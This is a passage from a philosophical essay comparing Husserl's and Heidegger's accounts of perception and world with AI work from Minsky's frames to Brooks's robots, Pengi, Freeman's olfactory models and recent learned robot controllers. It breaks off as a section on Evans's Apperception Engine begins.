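Minsky attached the defaults loosely, so the program can drop "Sunday best" without changing the rest of the frame. But it will do so only if someone has also given it the information that people do not swim in their best clothes.

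The party frame has no default for the present, so the program has to find out what it will be. Minsky used this to explain a story from a 1972 thesis by Eugene Charniak. Jane wonders whether Jack would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers understand at once that she wants to buy a present and has no money, although neither "present" nor "money" occurs in the story. With the party frame, a program could connect her thought about the kite to the question of whether Jack will like the present, and the silent bank to the question of where the money will come from. When a friend warns her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take "it" back, the program could work out that "it" is the new kite, since people return things to a shop only if they have recently bought them.

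Minsky offered his account of frames as a sketch. He admitted that he wrote as though it were obvious how a program attaches values to slots, when it was not. He also doubted whether the world is regular enough for anyone to list all the questions in advance.

### Dreyfus's comparison with Husserl

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, called Husserl "the grandfather of AI". Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* matches Husserl's theory to Minsky's part by part. Husserl held that the noema of a perception contains a rule for everything that the perceiver can expect with certainty of an object of that type, features that stay "inviolably the same" for as long as the perceiver takes it to be that object. These features correspond to the fixed top of Minsky's frame. The rule also sketches features that the object may but need not have, which correspond to the frame's defaults.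 Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, adds that Husserl called this structure a "frame".

Minsky's frames match Husserl's rules closely, but not exactly. Minsky conjectured that people never store a frame with empty slots. On this view, someone who hears that John kicked the ball will imagine a ball of a particular size and colour, perhaps like one they once owned. Husserl's novice, by contrast, has no particular markings in mind for the far side of the die. The rule $F$ allows a set of appearances, whereas a frame would store a single appearance that can be replaced.

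Dreyfus drew the comparison to argue that the two projects fail for the same reason. Husserl and Minsky both assumed that people's everyday familiarity with the world consists of beliefs that a patient investigator could write down. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, thought it consists largely of skills. *Representational and Nonrepresentational Intentionality* (1988), a Boston University dissertation, supports him in part, finding difficulties within Husserl's theory that resemble problems in artificial intelligence. Lotz (2016), in *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality*, replies that Dreyfus misunderstands both Husserl's method of setting aside the question of what exists and his account of our awareness of the background. Lotz also points out that the practical, living body is central to Husserl's own theory. In Husserl's account, perceiving the die depends on felt movement at every step,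 whereas Minsky's frame system needs only a label such as "move right".

### How a program chooses its frame

A frame helps a program only if the program has picked the right one. Suppose it has to interpret a room with balloons, a large cake and people in their best clothes. A birthday frame fits, but so might a frame for a wedding or a retirement party. To choose between them, the program must recognise what sort of occasion this is. If it needs another frame to do that, it must also recognise that this second frame applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that any program built on frames would fall into this regress. He thought people escape it because, unlike a system of frames, they are already in a situation.

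Minsky's essay contains an answer to this. In his scheme, a few features are enough to call up a frame, and the program then tests whether the frame fits. If it doesn't, the program can look for an excuse. A table with three visible legs may have a fourth behind a chair, and a chair that is much too small may be a toy. If no excuse works, the program uses the misfit to find a better frame. An object with four legs and a level surface but no back has "too few backs" to be a chair, and a stored link with that label leads from the chair frame to the frames for tables and benches. Minsky took this network of labelled links from his colleague Patrick Winston.

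Following a link requires no further frame, so the regress stops. Dreyfus's argument would succeed only if every choice of a frame required an act of recognition with its own frame, but a program can be triggered directly by what it detects. The program may still choose the wrong frame. In a playroom a tiny chair is probably a toy, while in a furniture workshop it may be a mistake in the measurements. Minsky left such decisions to the program's current goals and to the larger frame for the surroundings, which the program must also have chosen correctly. It can try to identify the object and its surroundings together, as readers do with a smudged word and its sentence, but only among possibilities that are already linked. Minsky recognized that links could be missing. Although ten million frames could have about a hundred trillion links, he expected a mind to have too few, because it might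 never have had occasion to connect two particular frames.

Dreyfus called this the problem of relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor who learns either fact will see that it matters. Almost any fact can bear on almost any other in some circumstances, so nobody can list the relevant ones beforehand. Fodor, who believed the mind is a computer, conceded in 1983 that no one had any idea how a computer could bring a whole body of beliefs to bear on a single question.

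In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers reported that the problem of common-sense knowledge had blocked theoretical progress for a decade. This was strong evidence against handwritten frames, but it is much weaker evidence against machines in general. Language models now answer questions about Jane's kite and the allergic horse even though nobody wrote a frame for either, so machines can learn at least some of what looked impossible to program.

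The problem also defeats Minsky more directly than it does Husserl. If association and interest awaken people's expectations, as Husserl thought, people do not have to search for the ones that suit a situation. Dreyfus's solution, that tasks draw experienced people towards what matters, is similar. It leaves engineers with the problem of how anything could interest a machine, which Minsky dealt with only by giving his programs lists of goals.

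### The infinite task

Husserl once described phenomenology as an "infinite task". Dreyfus and Dreyfus take this as an admission of defeat. For twenty-five years, they write, Husserl tried to spell out how people represent everyday objects, and kept finding he had to include more of what people know about everything else. The study of spatial things led him to nature as a whole, and then to humanity and culture. He complained of the noema's "tremendous complication", and at seventy-five he called himself a perpetual beginner. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think Minsky had started on the same endless task when he wrote that merely constructing a base of common-sense knowledge was "a major intellectual research problem".

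McIntyre quotes the same phrase but finds no despair in it. On his reading, Husserl always knew that mental life is immensely rich and never doubted that reason could make sense of it. A task can be endless without being hopeless, as the study of the whole numbers is. But mathematicians can write down a short list of axioms for the whole numbers and derive the rest, while Husserl's rules kept growing, if Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right. The infinite task counts heavily against Minsky's method, because a program has to run on whatever rules its programmers have managed to write. It hardly counts against Husserl's claim that perception follows rules, since a philosopher can publish an unfinished description and return to it later.

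### Formal rules and material rules

A *formal rule*, such as "Wherever you find AB, write BA", operates on the shape of symbols or states, whatever they mean. A *material rule* mentions what the states are about, such as the rule that a solid thing shows a further side to anyone who walks round it. As Searle insisted, programs work by formal rules. A program can therefore follow Husserl's rules just as they are if they are formal, but if they are material, Mensch has to explain how a program could follow them at all.

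Dreyfus thought Husserl's rules were probably formal. In his introduction to a 1982 collection on Husserl and cognitive science, which McIntyre quotes, he conceded that it was hard to determine whether Husserl had held a computational theory of mind. But he saw considerable evidence that Husserl regarded noemata as "complex formal structures", and no evidence that Husserl ever thought of the rules as semantic, that is, as depending on what the noemata mean.

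McIntyre's 1986 reply supplies the missing evidence. When someone sees a tree, the sense "tree" in the noema limits what else the person can expect of it. It may turn out to be an oak or an elm, and black or brown on the far side. The person expects these things because of what trees are, not because of any shape the sense "tree" might have. Husserl described his rules in the same way throughout. He wrote that each category of object prescribes how a perceiver can come to know its objects more fully. He defined the horizon of an experience as further experiences *of the same object*, so the definition itself refers to what the experiences are about. He called his theories of how spatial things appear "non-formal". In the *Ideas* he divided the sciences of essences, which study what must be true of things of a given kind, into formal and material ones, and put phenomenology among the material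 ones. He also wrote there that any attempt at a mathematics of experience would fail at once.

McIntyre is clearly right about what Husserl said about his rules, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot carry them out. Husserl also counted geometry as a material science, because it is about space, and computers prove theorems in geometry by formal rules. Phenomenology differed from geometry in its vagueness. Dreyfus and Dreyfus mention his examples of everyday shapes such as "scalloped" and "lens-shaped", which, unlike circles, have no exact definitions. A program can learn to handle such shapes from many examples without a definition, so their vagueness is more of an obstacle to writing axioms than to using a machine.

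### The regress of signs

McIntyre also cites an argument of Husserl's against the view that people think by means of mental signs. Suppose that a person thinks of the die by having a sign for it in mind. A sign stands for something only if someone takes it to, so the person must have a further mental state, directed at the sign, in which they take it to stand for the die. If that state also needs a sign, the person must interpret the second sign as well, and so on without end, and will never think of the die. Husserl concluded that some mental states must be about things without the help of signs, and he held that meanings make this possible.

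McIntyre recognises that defenders of the computational theory can answer the regress of signs. They say that the brain or the computer never interprets its symbols. It responds to their shapes, as a lock responds to the shape of a key, and so it needs no further symbols. This stops the regress in the same way that Minsky's links stop the regress of frames. But if nothing in the system takes the symbols to stand for anything, their meaning must come from something else. Husserl's argument leaves room for symbols in the machinery of thought, but it rules them out as the source of meaning if symbols have meaning only when someone interprets them.

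On McIntyre's reading, Husserl thought that meanings need no such source. They represent by nature, and philosophers can describe this property but cannot reduce it to anything else. This is a problem for Mensch, who argued against Searle that intentionality is *not* an irreducible primitive. If McIntyre is right, Husserl agreed with Searle on that point, and Mensch has adopted Husserl's description of synthesis without the theory of meaning that went with it. Mensch could reply that Husserl's later work on association shows how meaning builds up from lower-level processes. But McIntyre draws on texts from 1900 to 1931, so he is not relying only on Husserl's early work.

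### Lopes's case for a computational Husserl

McIntyre's article persuaded many phenomenologists that Husserl's theory has little to do with computation. Lopes (2022), in *Phenomenology as Proto-Computationalism*, thinks the article rests on a mistake about Fodor, who distinguished the laws of psychology from the mechanisms that carry them out. One such law is that people who want ice cream and believe there is some at a party tend to go to the party. This law is about what people want and believe. Fodor kept such laws and held only that the brain carries them out by working on symbols according to their shape. So a theory can state its laws in terms of meaning and still be computational.

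The distinction is good, but the accusation against McIntyre is partly unfair. He does not say that Fodor reduced meaning to the shape of symbols. He attributes to Fodor the view that a thought is about a particular man because of a causal connection with that man, and he notes that Fodor criticised attempts to derive meaning from the relations among mental states. But McIntyre does overlook that Husserl could have held a computational theory of the mechanism of thought while describing experience in terms of meaning.

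Lopes argues that Husserl did hold one, more than twenty years before the *Ideas*. In an 1891 essay, "On the Logic of Signs", Husserl noticed that people reason quickly with symbols whose meaning they hardly consider, yet their conclusions are mostly true. A person who has learned that $a=b$, $b=c$, $c=d$ and $d=e$ may find it obvious that $a=e$ without consciously going through the steps. Chance associations would not explain why such conclusions are mostly true, because people associate salt with pepper whether or not anything true follows. Husserl attributed this reasoning to a "natural psychological mechanism of symbolic inference", which Lopes takes to mean that the symbols are arranged so that true ones lead to true ones. Fodor later explained reasoning in the same way.

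Lopes also relies on a passage from 1900 in which Husserl compares thinking to a calculating machine. Physical laws explain how the machine produces its results, and these are not the laws of arithmetic, although the results agree with arithmetic. Husserl then considers whether "our thinking machine" might not work similarly. Lopes concludes that Husserl was "fully committed" to computational processes of thought, but this is too strong. In German the sentence is a question, and Lopes concedes that "our thinking machine" may refer to an imaginary person Husserl had just described, who never breaks a law of logic. Husserl wanted to show that the laws of logic would differ from causal laws even in such a case, and he could assume a mechanism for the sake of that argument. The 1891 essay is better evidence because there he proposed the mechanism to explain how people actually think.

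Lopes and McIntyre are therefore less opposed than they seem. Husserl could have believed both that a mechanism sensitive only to form produces our reasoning and that phenomenology, which sets causes aside, has to describe reasoning in terms of rules about its content. In the 1900 passage, he said that explaining a thought causally and assessing whether it is correct remain distinct.

For Mensch, it matters more which mental processes the mechanism is supposed to explain. Lopes (2024), in *Cognitive Science, Phenomenology, and the Unity of Science*, assigns symbolic mechanisms to active synthesis, such as judging and calculating, and associative mechanisms, such as modern neural networks, to passive synthesis. Seeing a die as a solid thing mainly involves passive synthesis. So even if Lopes is right about the 1891 essay, that does not show that Husserl had a formal rule for the die. On this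 reading, someone building a perceiver would do better to train a network than to write frames.

### Carrying out a material rule by form alone

A trained network still runs on a computer, which handles numbers without regard to what they measure. Whichever method the engineer chooses, a system that responds only to form has to carry out a rule about solid things. A simple device can carry out part of the rule for the die in this way. It has a wheel with four squiggles on its rim, behind a window that shows two neighbouring squiggles at a time. Whenever the viewer walks a quarter of the way round the table to the right, a ratchet turns the wheel one place. If we read the squiggles in order as the two, the three, the five and the four, the window always shows the side faces in view: the two and the three, then the three and the five, then the five and the four, then the four and the two.

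The ratchet responds to notches in the wheel and to nothing about dice. The wheel keeps in step with the die because it meets a condition that we can write as

$$I(T(s,k)) = M(I(s),k).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the wheel, $k$ is the viewer's movement and $T$ is the formal rule that gives the wheel's next state. $I$ is the interpretation, which assigns a view of the die to each state, and $M$ is the material rule that determines which view follows from which. The condition is that we get the same result whether we turn the wheel and then read it, or read it and then work out what someone walking round a die would see next.

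The philosopher John Haugeland gave this answer in general terms when he said that in a well-built formal system, if you take care of the symbols' form, their meaning will take care of itself. Lopes cites a similar remark by Theodor Adorno, who wrote that a calculating machine's correct results seem unrelated to its physical workings only if we ignore how it was built. The builder of the wheel knew about dice and put the squiggles in the right order. A learning system could reach the same order without such a builder by changing its predictions whenever they failed.

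So a system that responds only to form can carry out a material rule, but the wheel does so only within narrow limits. If the die is hollow, the wheel will keep showing a squiggle for the five. An engineer can add parts for hollow dice and misnumbered ones, as Minsky added excuses to his frames, but a person who understands the die as a solid thing can also cope with damage nobody anticipated. To match this, a formal system would need general rules about solids, or enough experience to make up for lacking them.

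The condition also does not determine what the squiggles mean. Someone at a crossroads who can see the roads to the north and east will see the roads to the east and south after a quarter turn to the right. The same wheel, turned by the same ratchet, also tracks what this person sees, so its form alone does not make it a model of a die.

Its connection with the viewer's walk round a particular die might settle the matter, as Fodor's causal theory would suggest. McIntyre explains that this would not have satisfied Husserl, because a causal connection can explain which object an experience is related to, but Husserl wanted to explain what the object is taken to be. A man looks under his bed, sees a coiled rope, screams "Snake!" and runs. The rope caused his experience, so in one sense he saw a rope, but his experience was *as of* a snake, and would have been even if there had been nothing under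 the bed.

A defender of Mensch could say that expectations explain this as well. The man took the rope for a snake because he expected it to move and bite. If a machine had a large enough network of expectations about weight, shadow, touch and hidden sides, there would be very little room for reading its states as being about crossroads. This reply is reasonable and explains much more than the wheel does. McIntyre objects that the machine would still not do anything *because of* what its symbols mean. He agrees with the philosopher Fred Dretske that someone who is really adding handles the numerals partly because of what they mean to her. On this view, the network would only be an excellent simulation. Fodor's distinction helps Mensch, since a process can be sensitive to meaning at the level of its laws and to form at the level of its mechanism. But Fodor started from people, who plainly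 have thoughts with meaning, and asked how their brains carry them out. Mensch would first have to show that the machine has such thoughts.

In section 75 of the first book of the *Ideas*, Husserl left open whether some procedure could replace what we find in experience with exact ideals, and so provide the basis for a "mathesis of experience", a mathematical science of it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus connect this with Leibniz's dream of formalising everything. But Husserl described the procedure as a counterpart that would exist alongside descriptive phenomenology, so McIntyre compares it to what Searle called weak AI, which fits Husserl's wording better. A mathesis of experience would give Mensch's machine the rules it needs in a form it could follow. It would be exact because it left out the vagueness of lived experience, so Husserl could have welcomed the rules without agreeing that a machine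 following them perceived anything.

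## Robots without internal models and what it takes to have a world

Husserl, Minsky and Mensch all describe a perceiver who receives data and puts them in order. Heidegger thought this was the wrong place to begin. A carpenter reaches for a hammer because there is a nail to drive in, without first seeing a brown and grey shape and working out that it is a hammer. The carpenter may not notice its colour at all. In the 1980s a few researchers, some with Heidegger in mind, built machines that kept no detailed model of their surroundings. Philosophers then asked whether such a machine could have a world if nothing mattered to it.

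### The hammer and its web of purposes

Heidegger held that a hammer is a hammer only through its place in a chain of purposes, which also includes the nails, the wood and the carpenter's skill. The carpenter uses the hammer to drive nails, drives nails to fasten boards, and fastens boards to make a roof so that someone has shelter from the rain. Heidegger called things that we meet in this way *ready-to-hand*, and things that we merely look at, such as a lump of iron in a laboratory, *present-at-hand*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* describes how a fountain pen that is ready for use leads the writer to the paper, which leads to the desk and chair, and finally to the right posture for writing.

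A world, in Heidegger's sense, is this web of references, not the collection of things in it. In *Being and Time* (1927), he supported the distinction by describing what happens when our dealings with things break down. If the head flies off the hammer, every object in the workshop is still there, but the hammer now appears as something merely present, a stick and a piece of metal.

Someone who starts with data could try to add purposes afterwards by labelling a certain shape "for hammering". Heidegger thought this label would be one more bare fact about the object. Dreyfus objects in the same way to Minsky's belief that a few million stored facts about objects, including their functions, would give a program common sense. According to the encyclopedia, useful things also need not correspond one to one with physical objects. Two chopsticks make one utensil, for example, and the same stone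 can be used as a hammer and later as a doorstop.

Heidegger's objection is about what people experience. It doesn't show that nothing inside them orders data, and light still has to reach the carpenter's eye. Dreyfus accepts this, and asks how an organism that takes in only physical energy can come to find itself among things it needs or can use. Husserl also came to warn against starting with data, so the more important difference between him and Heidegger is about purposes. Even a complete rule for how the die looks from every side wouldn't explain why anyone should want to throw it.

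### The stone, the lizard and the human being

In lectures from 1929 and 1930, Heidegger compared three cases. A stone has no world, an animal is "poor in world", and a human being forms a world. A stone lying in the sun gets warm, but neither the sun nor the ground is there for it in any way. A lizard seeks out a warm rock and will look for it again after being carried off, but Heidegger doubted that the lizard meets the rock *as* a rock. He also cited an experiment in which a researcher cut off a bee's abdomen while the bee was drinking honey. The bee went on drinking as the honey ran out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the honey had captivated the bee, which never recognised that honey was there or that there was too much of it. In the chapter *The Thematic Exposition of the Problem of World*, he defined a world as including the manifestness of beings as beings, which the bee lacks.

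The bee is weak evidence for so large a claim, because the experiment shows only that a signal from the abdomen normally stops the bee from feeding. That is compatible with many views about what honey is like for a bee. The comparison is more useful for separating two standards. The lizard meets the lower one because warmth makes a difference to how things go for it, whether or not it meets the higher one by grasping the rock as a rock. Dreyfus mostly applies the lower standard to machines, saying that he is putting uniquely human meaning aside to concentrate on the significance that people share with animals. He even thinks that people often act without experiencing things as the things they are. Someone absorbed in leaving a room does not experience the door as a door, or at all, but only feels drawn to go out.

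### Brooks's robots

Many early mobile robots built a model of the room from camera images, used it to plan their actions and then carried out the plan. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan no longer fitted the room. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, described a different design, in which he built controllers in layers that each connected sensors to motors by a short route. In an early robot called Allen, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept working whatever the higher one did.

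Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's group, collected drink cans from the laboratory's offices. One part of the controller drove Herbert up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The can's presence set off each movement in turn, so Herbert did not need a map that showed it.

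Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the best model of the world is the world itself. Dreyfus had written in 1972 that the meaningful objects around us are "the world itself" rather than a model stored in the mind. Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him, but credited Dreyfus with seeing how closely people's dealings with the world depend on having bodies. He also objected when critics said he had banned all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that takes its title from one of Brooks's papers, quotes his answer that a robot may have "representations which are partial models of the world".

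Dreyfus called this an important advance. A program that stores a description of the room has to work out which parts to revise whenever something changes, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*. Brooks's robots mostly escape it because they store so little. But Dreyfus thought they had avoided the problem rather than solved it, because they respond only to a few fixed features their sensors can pick up. Nothing in Herbert's design could make it relevant whether someone has finished a drink. Dreyfus compared the robots to ants, and thought Brooks was wrong to leave learning for later.

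Husserl's theory also suggests that a robot that keeps no record of earlier views and expects no particular later ones cannot be surprised to find that a die is hollow, because it only receives the next reading. The more strictly a designer follows Brooks's slogan, the less the robot has of the horizon that, for Husserl, lets us experience a thing as having a far side. The partial models that Brooks allowed could supply some of that horizon.

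In the 1990s Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to move from insect-like robots to a humanoid one, Cog, which they hoped would speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Brooks was more doubtful, and wondered whether living systems have some necessary feature that "at this point we simply do not get".

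### Pengi

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that researchers can study complete agents without robots, because operating systems and databases are also real environments in which a program can act. Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, had already tested similar ideas in software. Their paper *Pengi* (1987) introduced a program that played the video game Pengo without an explicit model of the game's world. The player moves a penguin around a board and tries to kill bees by kicking blocks of ice at them, while the bees kick blocks back.

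A conventional program might give two bees the names BEE-34 and BEE-35 and keep track of each. Pengi instead has an entity called the-bee-I-am-chasing. Different bees can play this role at different times, and Pengi treats them all alike. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, call this *deictic* representation, after words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. Pengi picks things out by their relation to the player and what the player is doing with them.

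Suppose no block is in line with a bee, but the penguin could kick one block to the right so that it would stop against another, in line with the bee. A planner would write down four steps: go to the left of the first block, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. It would then have to keep checking that the bee had not wandered off. Pengi, which has no such list, detects the arrangement of the two blocks and moves the penguin to the first one. Once that block has stopped in line with the bee, Pengi detects a block beside the penguin with a clear path to a bee, and kicks it. The planner would make this last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi responds to the current state of the board and doesn't use the fact that the kick completes a longer manoeuvre.

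Agre and Chapman report that Pengi played "a pretty decent game". It dropped a manoeuvre when something went wrong, took opportunities as they arose, and combined its moves in useful ways they had not foreseen. It also regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle.

Agre drew a "rough analogy" between deictic representation and Heidegger's ready-to-hand. Dreyfus thinks that Agre understood Heidegger better in one respect than Dreyfus did at the time. Dreyfus had taken the ready-to-hand to be a class of objects, equipment, while Pengi responds to what things are *for*. But a rule fixes Pengi's response: if a block with a certain function is close enough, kick it. Pengi does not learn, so playing one game does not change how it responds in the next, and the programmers decided beforehand everything that could be relevant. Dreyfus concluded that Pengi, like Brooks's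 robots, avoids the frame problem. The circuit that selects Pengi's actions also has no memory, so its output depends only on its present input. If Husserl was right about melodies, such a circuit could not hear one on its own.

Agre and Chapman claimed only that Pengi was a study of improvised action. They thought that many activities need plans, but that a plan helps only someone who already has the practical know-how to use it. For example, three people who did not know the area walked from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway with one sentence of directions. The directions said to cross Essex Street, which had no sign at that point. The walkers also had to get round a fence that the directions left out and avoid mistaking a driveway for "the first right". Agre and Chapman doubted that anyone could list everything that such directions take for granted. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis*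 (1997) later offered partial formal tools for describing one thing that helps people follow such directions, the conventions and regularities that agents maintain in their surroundings as they act.

### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus found a more promising model in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley who studied how rabbits recognise smells. Skarda and Freeman describe the main experiment in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (1987). Freeman's group trained thirsty rabbits to lick in response to one odour, which was followed two seconds later by water, and only to sniff at another, which was not. A grid of 64 electrodes recorded electrical activity from the surface of each rabbit's olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. When a rabbit breathed in, the same wave appeared at every electrode, but its strength varied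 from point to point. The odour showed in this pattern of strengths, which the researchers could draw like a contour map, and not in the shape of the wave. From these maps they could tell the two odours apart far better than chance in four of the five rabbits. The fifth rabbit had not learned to distinguish the odours.

An odour's map stayed the same as long as the training did. Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, reports that when his group changed the reward paired with an odour, the map changed too, although the chemical was the same. One rabbit learned to recognise sawdust and then banana. When it smelled sawdust again, its map for sawdust was new. Freeman inferred that the bulb helps give odours their meaning and does not just register them.

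According to Freeman, when neurons fire together in response to an odour and a reward follows, the connections between them grow stronger, and they form an assembly for that odour. Hunger, thirst or danger then makes the neurons more excitable. If the rabbit sniffs the odour again, a few active receptors are enough to set off the whole assembly, which sets off the whole bulb. The bulb settles into a characteristic pattern of activity, called an *attractor*, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts on the sides. Each odour the rabbit knows has its own attractor. Learning a new odour adds another attractor and slightly alters all the rest. Freeman's group reproduced these effects in a computer model that used differential equations to describe pools of neurons.

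Dreyfus took this model to show how a brain could respond to significance directly. When a hungry rabbit smells a carrot, the odour selects a pattern in its brain that past experience has formed, and the pattern readies the rabbit to eat. The brain does not first represent the carrot and then infer that it is edible. Because each significant experience reshapes the whole set of attractors, the rabbit does not need to search stored facts for the relevant ones. Dreyfus therefore thought that the frame problem might not arise for the rabbit, though he added that it remained to be seen whether Freeman was on the right track.

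The evidence supports this more weakly than Dreyfus's summary suggests. Freeman wrote in an article for general readers that a new reward changed the map strikingly. But Skarda and Freeman had called the change between stages of training relatively small, and put it at 7% of the variation between sessions within a stage. The sawdust case shows that later learning affects an old response, but it doesn't show that sawdust had come to mean something different to the rabbit.

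The way the model learns also does not distinguish brains from machines in general. Freeman contrasted the brain with a computer memory in which each item has its own address. But in an artificial neural network, as in the model, learning one thing can alter the response to others, and Skarda and Freeman noted that such networks resemble their model. The rabbit's thirst distinguishes it more clearly from Freeman's computer model.

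### Wheeler's representations for action

Dreyfus set out these judgements in a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who also wanted a cognitive science based on Heidegger but saw no need to give up representations. An ordinary representation of a die might give its position on the table in coordinates that anyone could use. An *action-oriented* representation, as Wheeler calls it, contains only what the present action requires, from the agent's standpoint, such as "within reach, a little to the left". Pengi's the-bee-I-am-chasing is roughly this kind of representation. Wheeler thinks that skilled action often depends on such representations together with the body and the surroundings, and that in extreme cases the brain's contribution involves no representation.

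Dreyfus replied that this brings the frame problem back. A system with many action-oriented representations must still find the one that suits the moment, and Wheeler offered only what he called his "informed intuitions" about how it could. But Freeman's rabbit also has many attractors and must settle into the right one. Dreyfus explains this by past learning and present need, and he gives no reason why these could not also select among Wheeler's representations. The disagreement is also partly about the word "representation", since Skarda and Freeman say the rabbit's patterns encode information about odours, which many people would call representing them. The dissertation *Representational and Nonrepresentational Intentionality* concludes that a Heideggerian theory has to avoid mainly representations with the structure of language and logic, a structure Wheeler's do not need. Wheeler's reply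 therefore makes it doubtful that a machine must do without representations to have a world, but it doesn't explain how anything comes to matter to the machine.

### The body and its needs

Long before he read Freeman, Dreyfus had given a different reason for thinking that computers lack a world. He argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people recognise things through bodily skills, and that the body contributes three abilities no digital program had. It anticipates things in a partly open way, as Husserl's horizon requires. It grasps a whole before the parts, so that the whole gives the parts their meaning. It also transfers what it has learned from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye. His example of a failed anticipation is someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk. For a moment the person tastes neither, only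 something close to what Husserl called sensory data. Then the right expectation takes hold and the person can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour.

On this basis Dreyfus expected little further progress in computer speech recognition. Machines without bodies now transcribe speech very well, so that kind of recognition does not require a body. But Dreyfus also granted that people could in principle build an artificial embodied agent if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being.

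By 2007 Dreyfus put more emphasis on needs. A teacher who would otherwise ignore the windows notices them when the room is hot, because the heat is uncomfortable. What is relevant to someone depends on what they need and what they are trying to do. Something without needs could still detect the temperature and the windows, but on this view neither would call for a response. Dreyfus concluded that for a machine to have a world like ours, it would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of building such a model.

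Dreyfus argues first that having a world requires some needs, and then that it requires needs like ours. The second step is weaker, because he allows that things are significant for rabbits, whose needs are unlike ours. At most, he has shown that a machine must share many human needs to find the same things relevant as people do. A machine with other needs might have a different world.

John Haugeland thought a machine would require more than needs. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He retold a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later proposes that they forget the past, the snake answers that neither of them can. Haugeland thought that to follow the story, a reader has to know what it is to care about such a loss, and that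 only a being that cares who it is can know this. In later work he described this care as commitment to standards. Someone who believes a die is solid and then finds it hollow must refuse to accept both, and must check the die or give up a belief. A thirsty rabbit has needs but no commitments of this kind. Much of what Haugeland required is therefore needed to understand a world, not simply to have one, which was the subject of Dreyfus's requirement.

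### Giving a machine something to lose

If having a world requires having needs, engineers could try to build needs into a machine. Ezequiel Di Paolo tested a simple version of this in 2000 with simulated robots that steered towards lights. He used artificial evolution to select neural networks that steered the robots to the lights and kept the activity of their neurons within set limits. When a neuron's activity went outside its limits, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, a change the robots had never encountered. At first they turned away from the lights, but after a long period of change in their connections, they approached the lights again.

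These robots behave a little like the lizard that looks for its rock again, but the simulated lights did not keep the robots running. Di Paolo had selected networks in which approaching a light coincided with inner stability. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, and having them monitor and regulate their own condition, so that their actions would affect whether they survived.

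These needs could belong to the robot even though its designer chose them, since animals did not choose their needs either. The more serious difficulty is that something can depend on a thing without that thing mattering to it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting its own wax and goes out when the wax is gone, but nobody supposes that wax matters to the flame. Man and Damasio's robot would do much more than a flame, because it would monitor its condition and act to correct it. Whether this would make its condition matter *to the robot* is as hard to settle as whether a machine that uses earlier data is aware of the past.

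### Learned robot controllers

Neither Herbert nor Pengi could learn which things were relevant. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a controller that learns this from examples. The company trained one network on web images and text, recordings of several kinds of robot, and people's spoken instructions to robots. Given camera images and a command such as "clean the kitchen", the network first produces a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. Robots with this controller cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Nobody had written a frame for those kitchens, and the robots did not need clean plates themselves. This counts against Dreyfus's suggestion that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our surroundings only if it had a body and motives like ours.

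Later in 2025 the company added learning from success and failure, in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (a VLA is a vision-language-action model). A second network learned to estimate how far the robot was from completing its task. The company then trained the controller to favor movements that reduced this estimated distance, using the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who took over when it went wrong. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate at which the robots finished tasks and roughly halved their failures, and one robot made espresso for thirteen hours.

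Dreyfus complained that Pengi did not learn and had no sense of whether a response was making the situation better or worse. The espresso robot learns, and its second network estimates whether things are getting better or worse. But it estimates this only for the task the company set, and people decide which attempts count as successes. The robot also improves through rounds of retraining, whereas Dreyfus thought that each significant experience changes how a person or an animal finds the next situation. This last difference is a matter of engineering, because a controller that updated itself as it worked would remove it.

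A spilled espresso lowers a number that the company uses in training, but it does not leave the robot thirsty, damaged or short of power. So the robot lacks the needs of its own that Dreyfus required, although it produces much of the behaviour that he thought depended on them. If he was right that having a world requires such needs, a robot can find its way around a stranger's kitchen without having a world.

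## The Apperception Engine, a program built on Kant's account of synthesis

Brooks kept the internal models of his robots as small as he could, whereas Richard Evans, a researcher at DeepMind and Imperial College London, wrote a program that does almost nothing except build models. The Apperception Engine takes a series of sensor readings and searches for a set of lasting objects, with laws governing them, that would account for the readings. Evans took the design from the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where Kant asked what a mind must do with its sensations before it can experience anything. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) argues that this question is about intentionality, not knowledge. Philosophers of knowledge usually assume that people have beliefs and ask which are justified. Kant, on Evans's reading, asked how a mind comes to be directed at objects at all. Mensch tried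 to explain the same thing in his reply to Searle.

### Combination under rules in one consciousness

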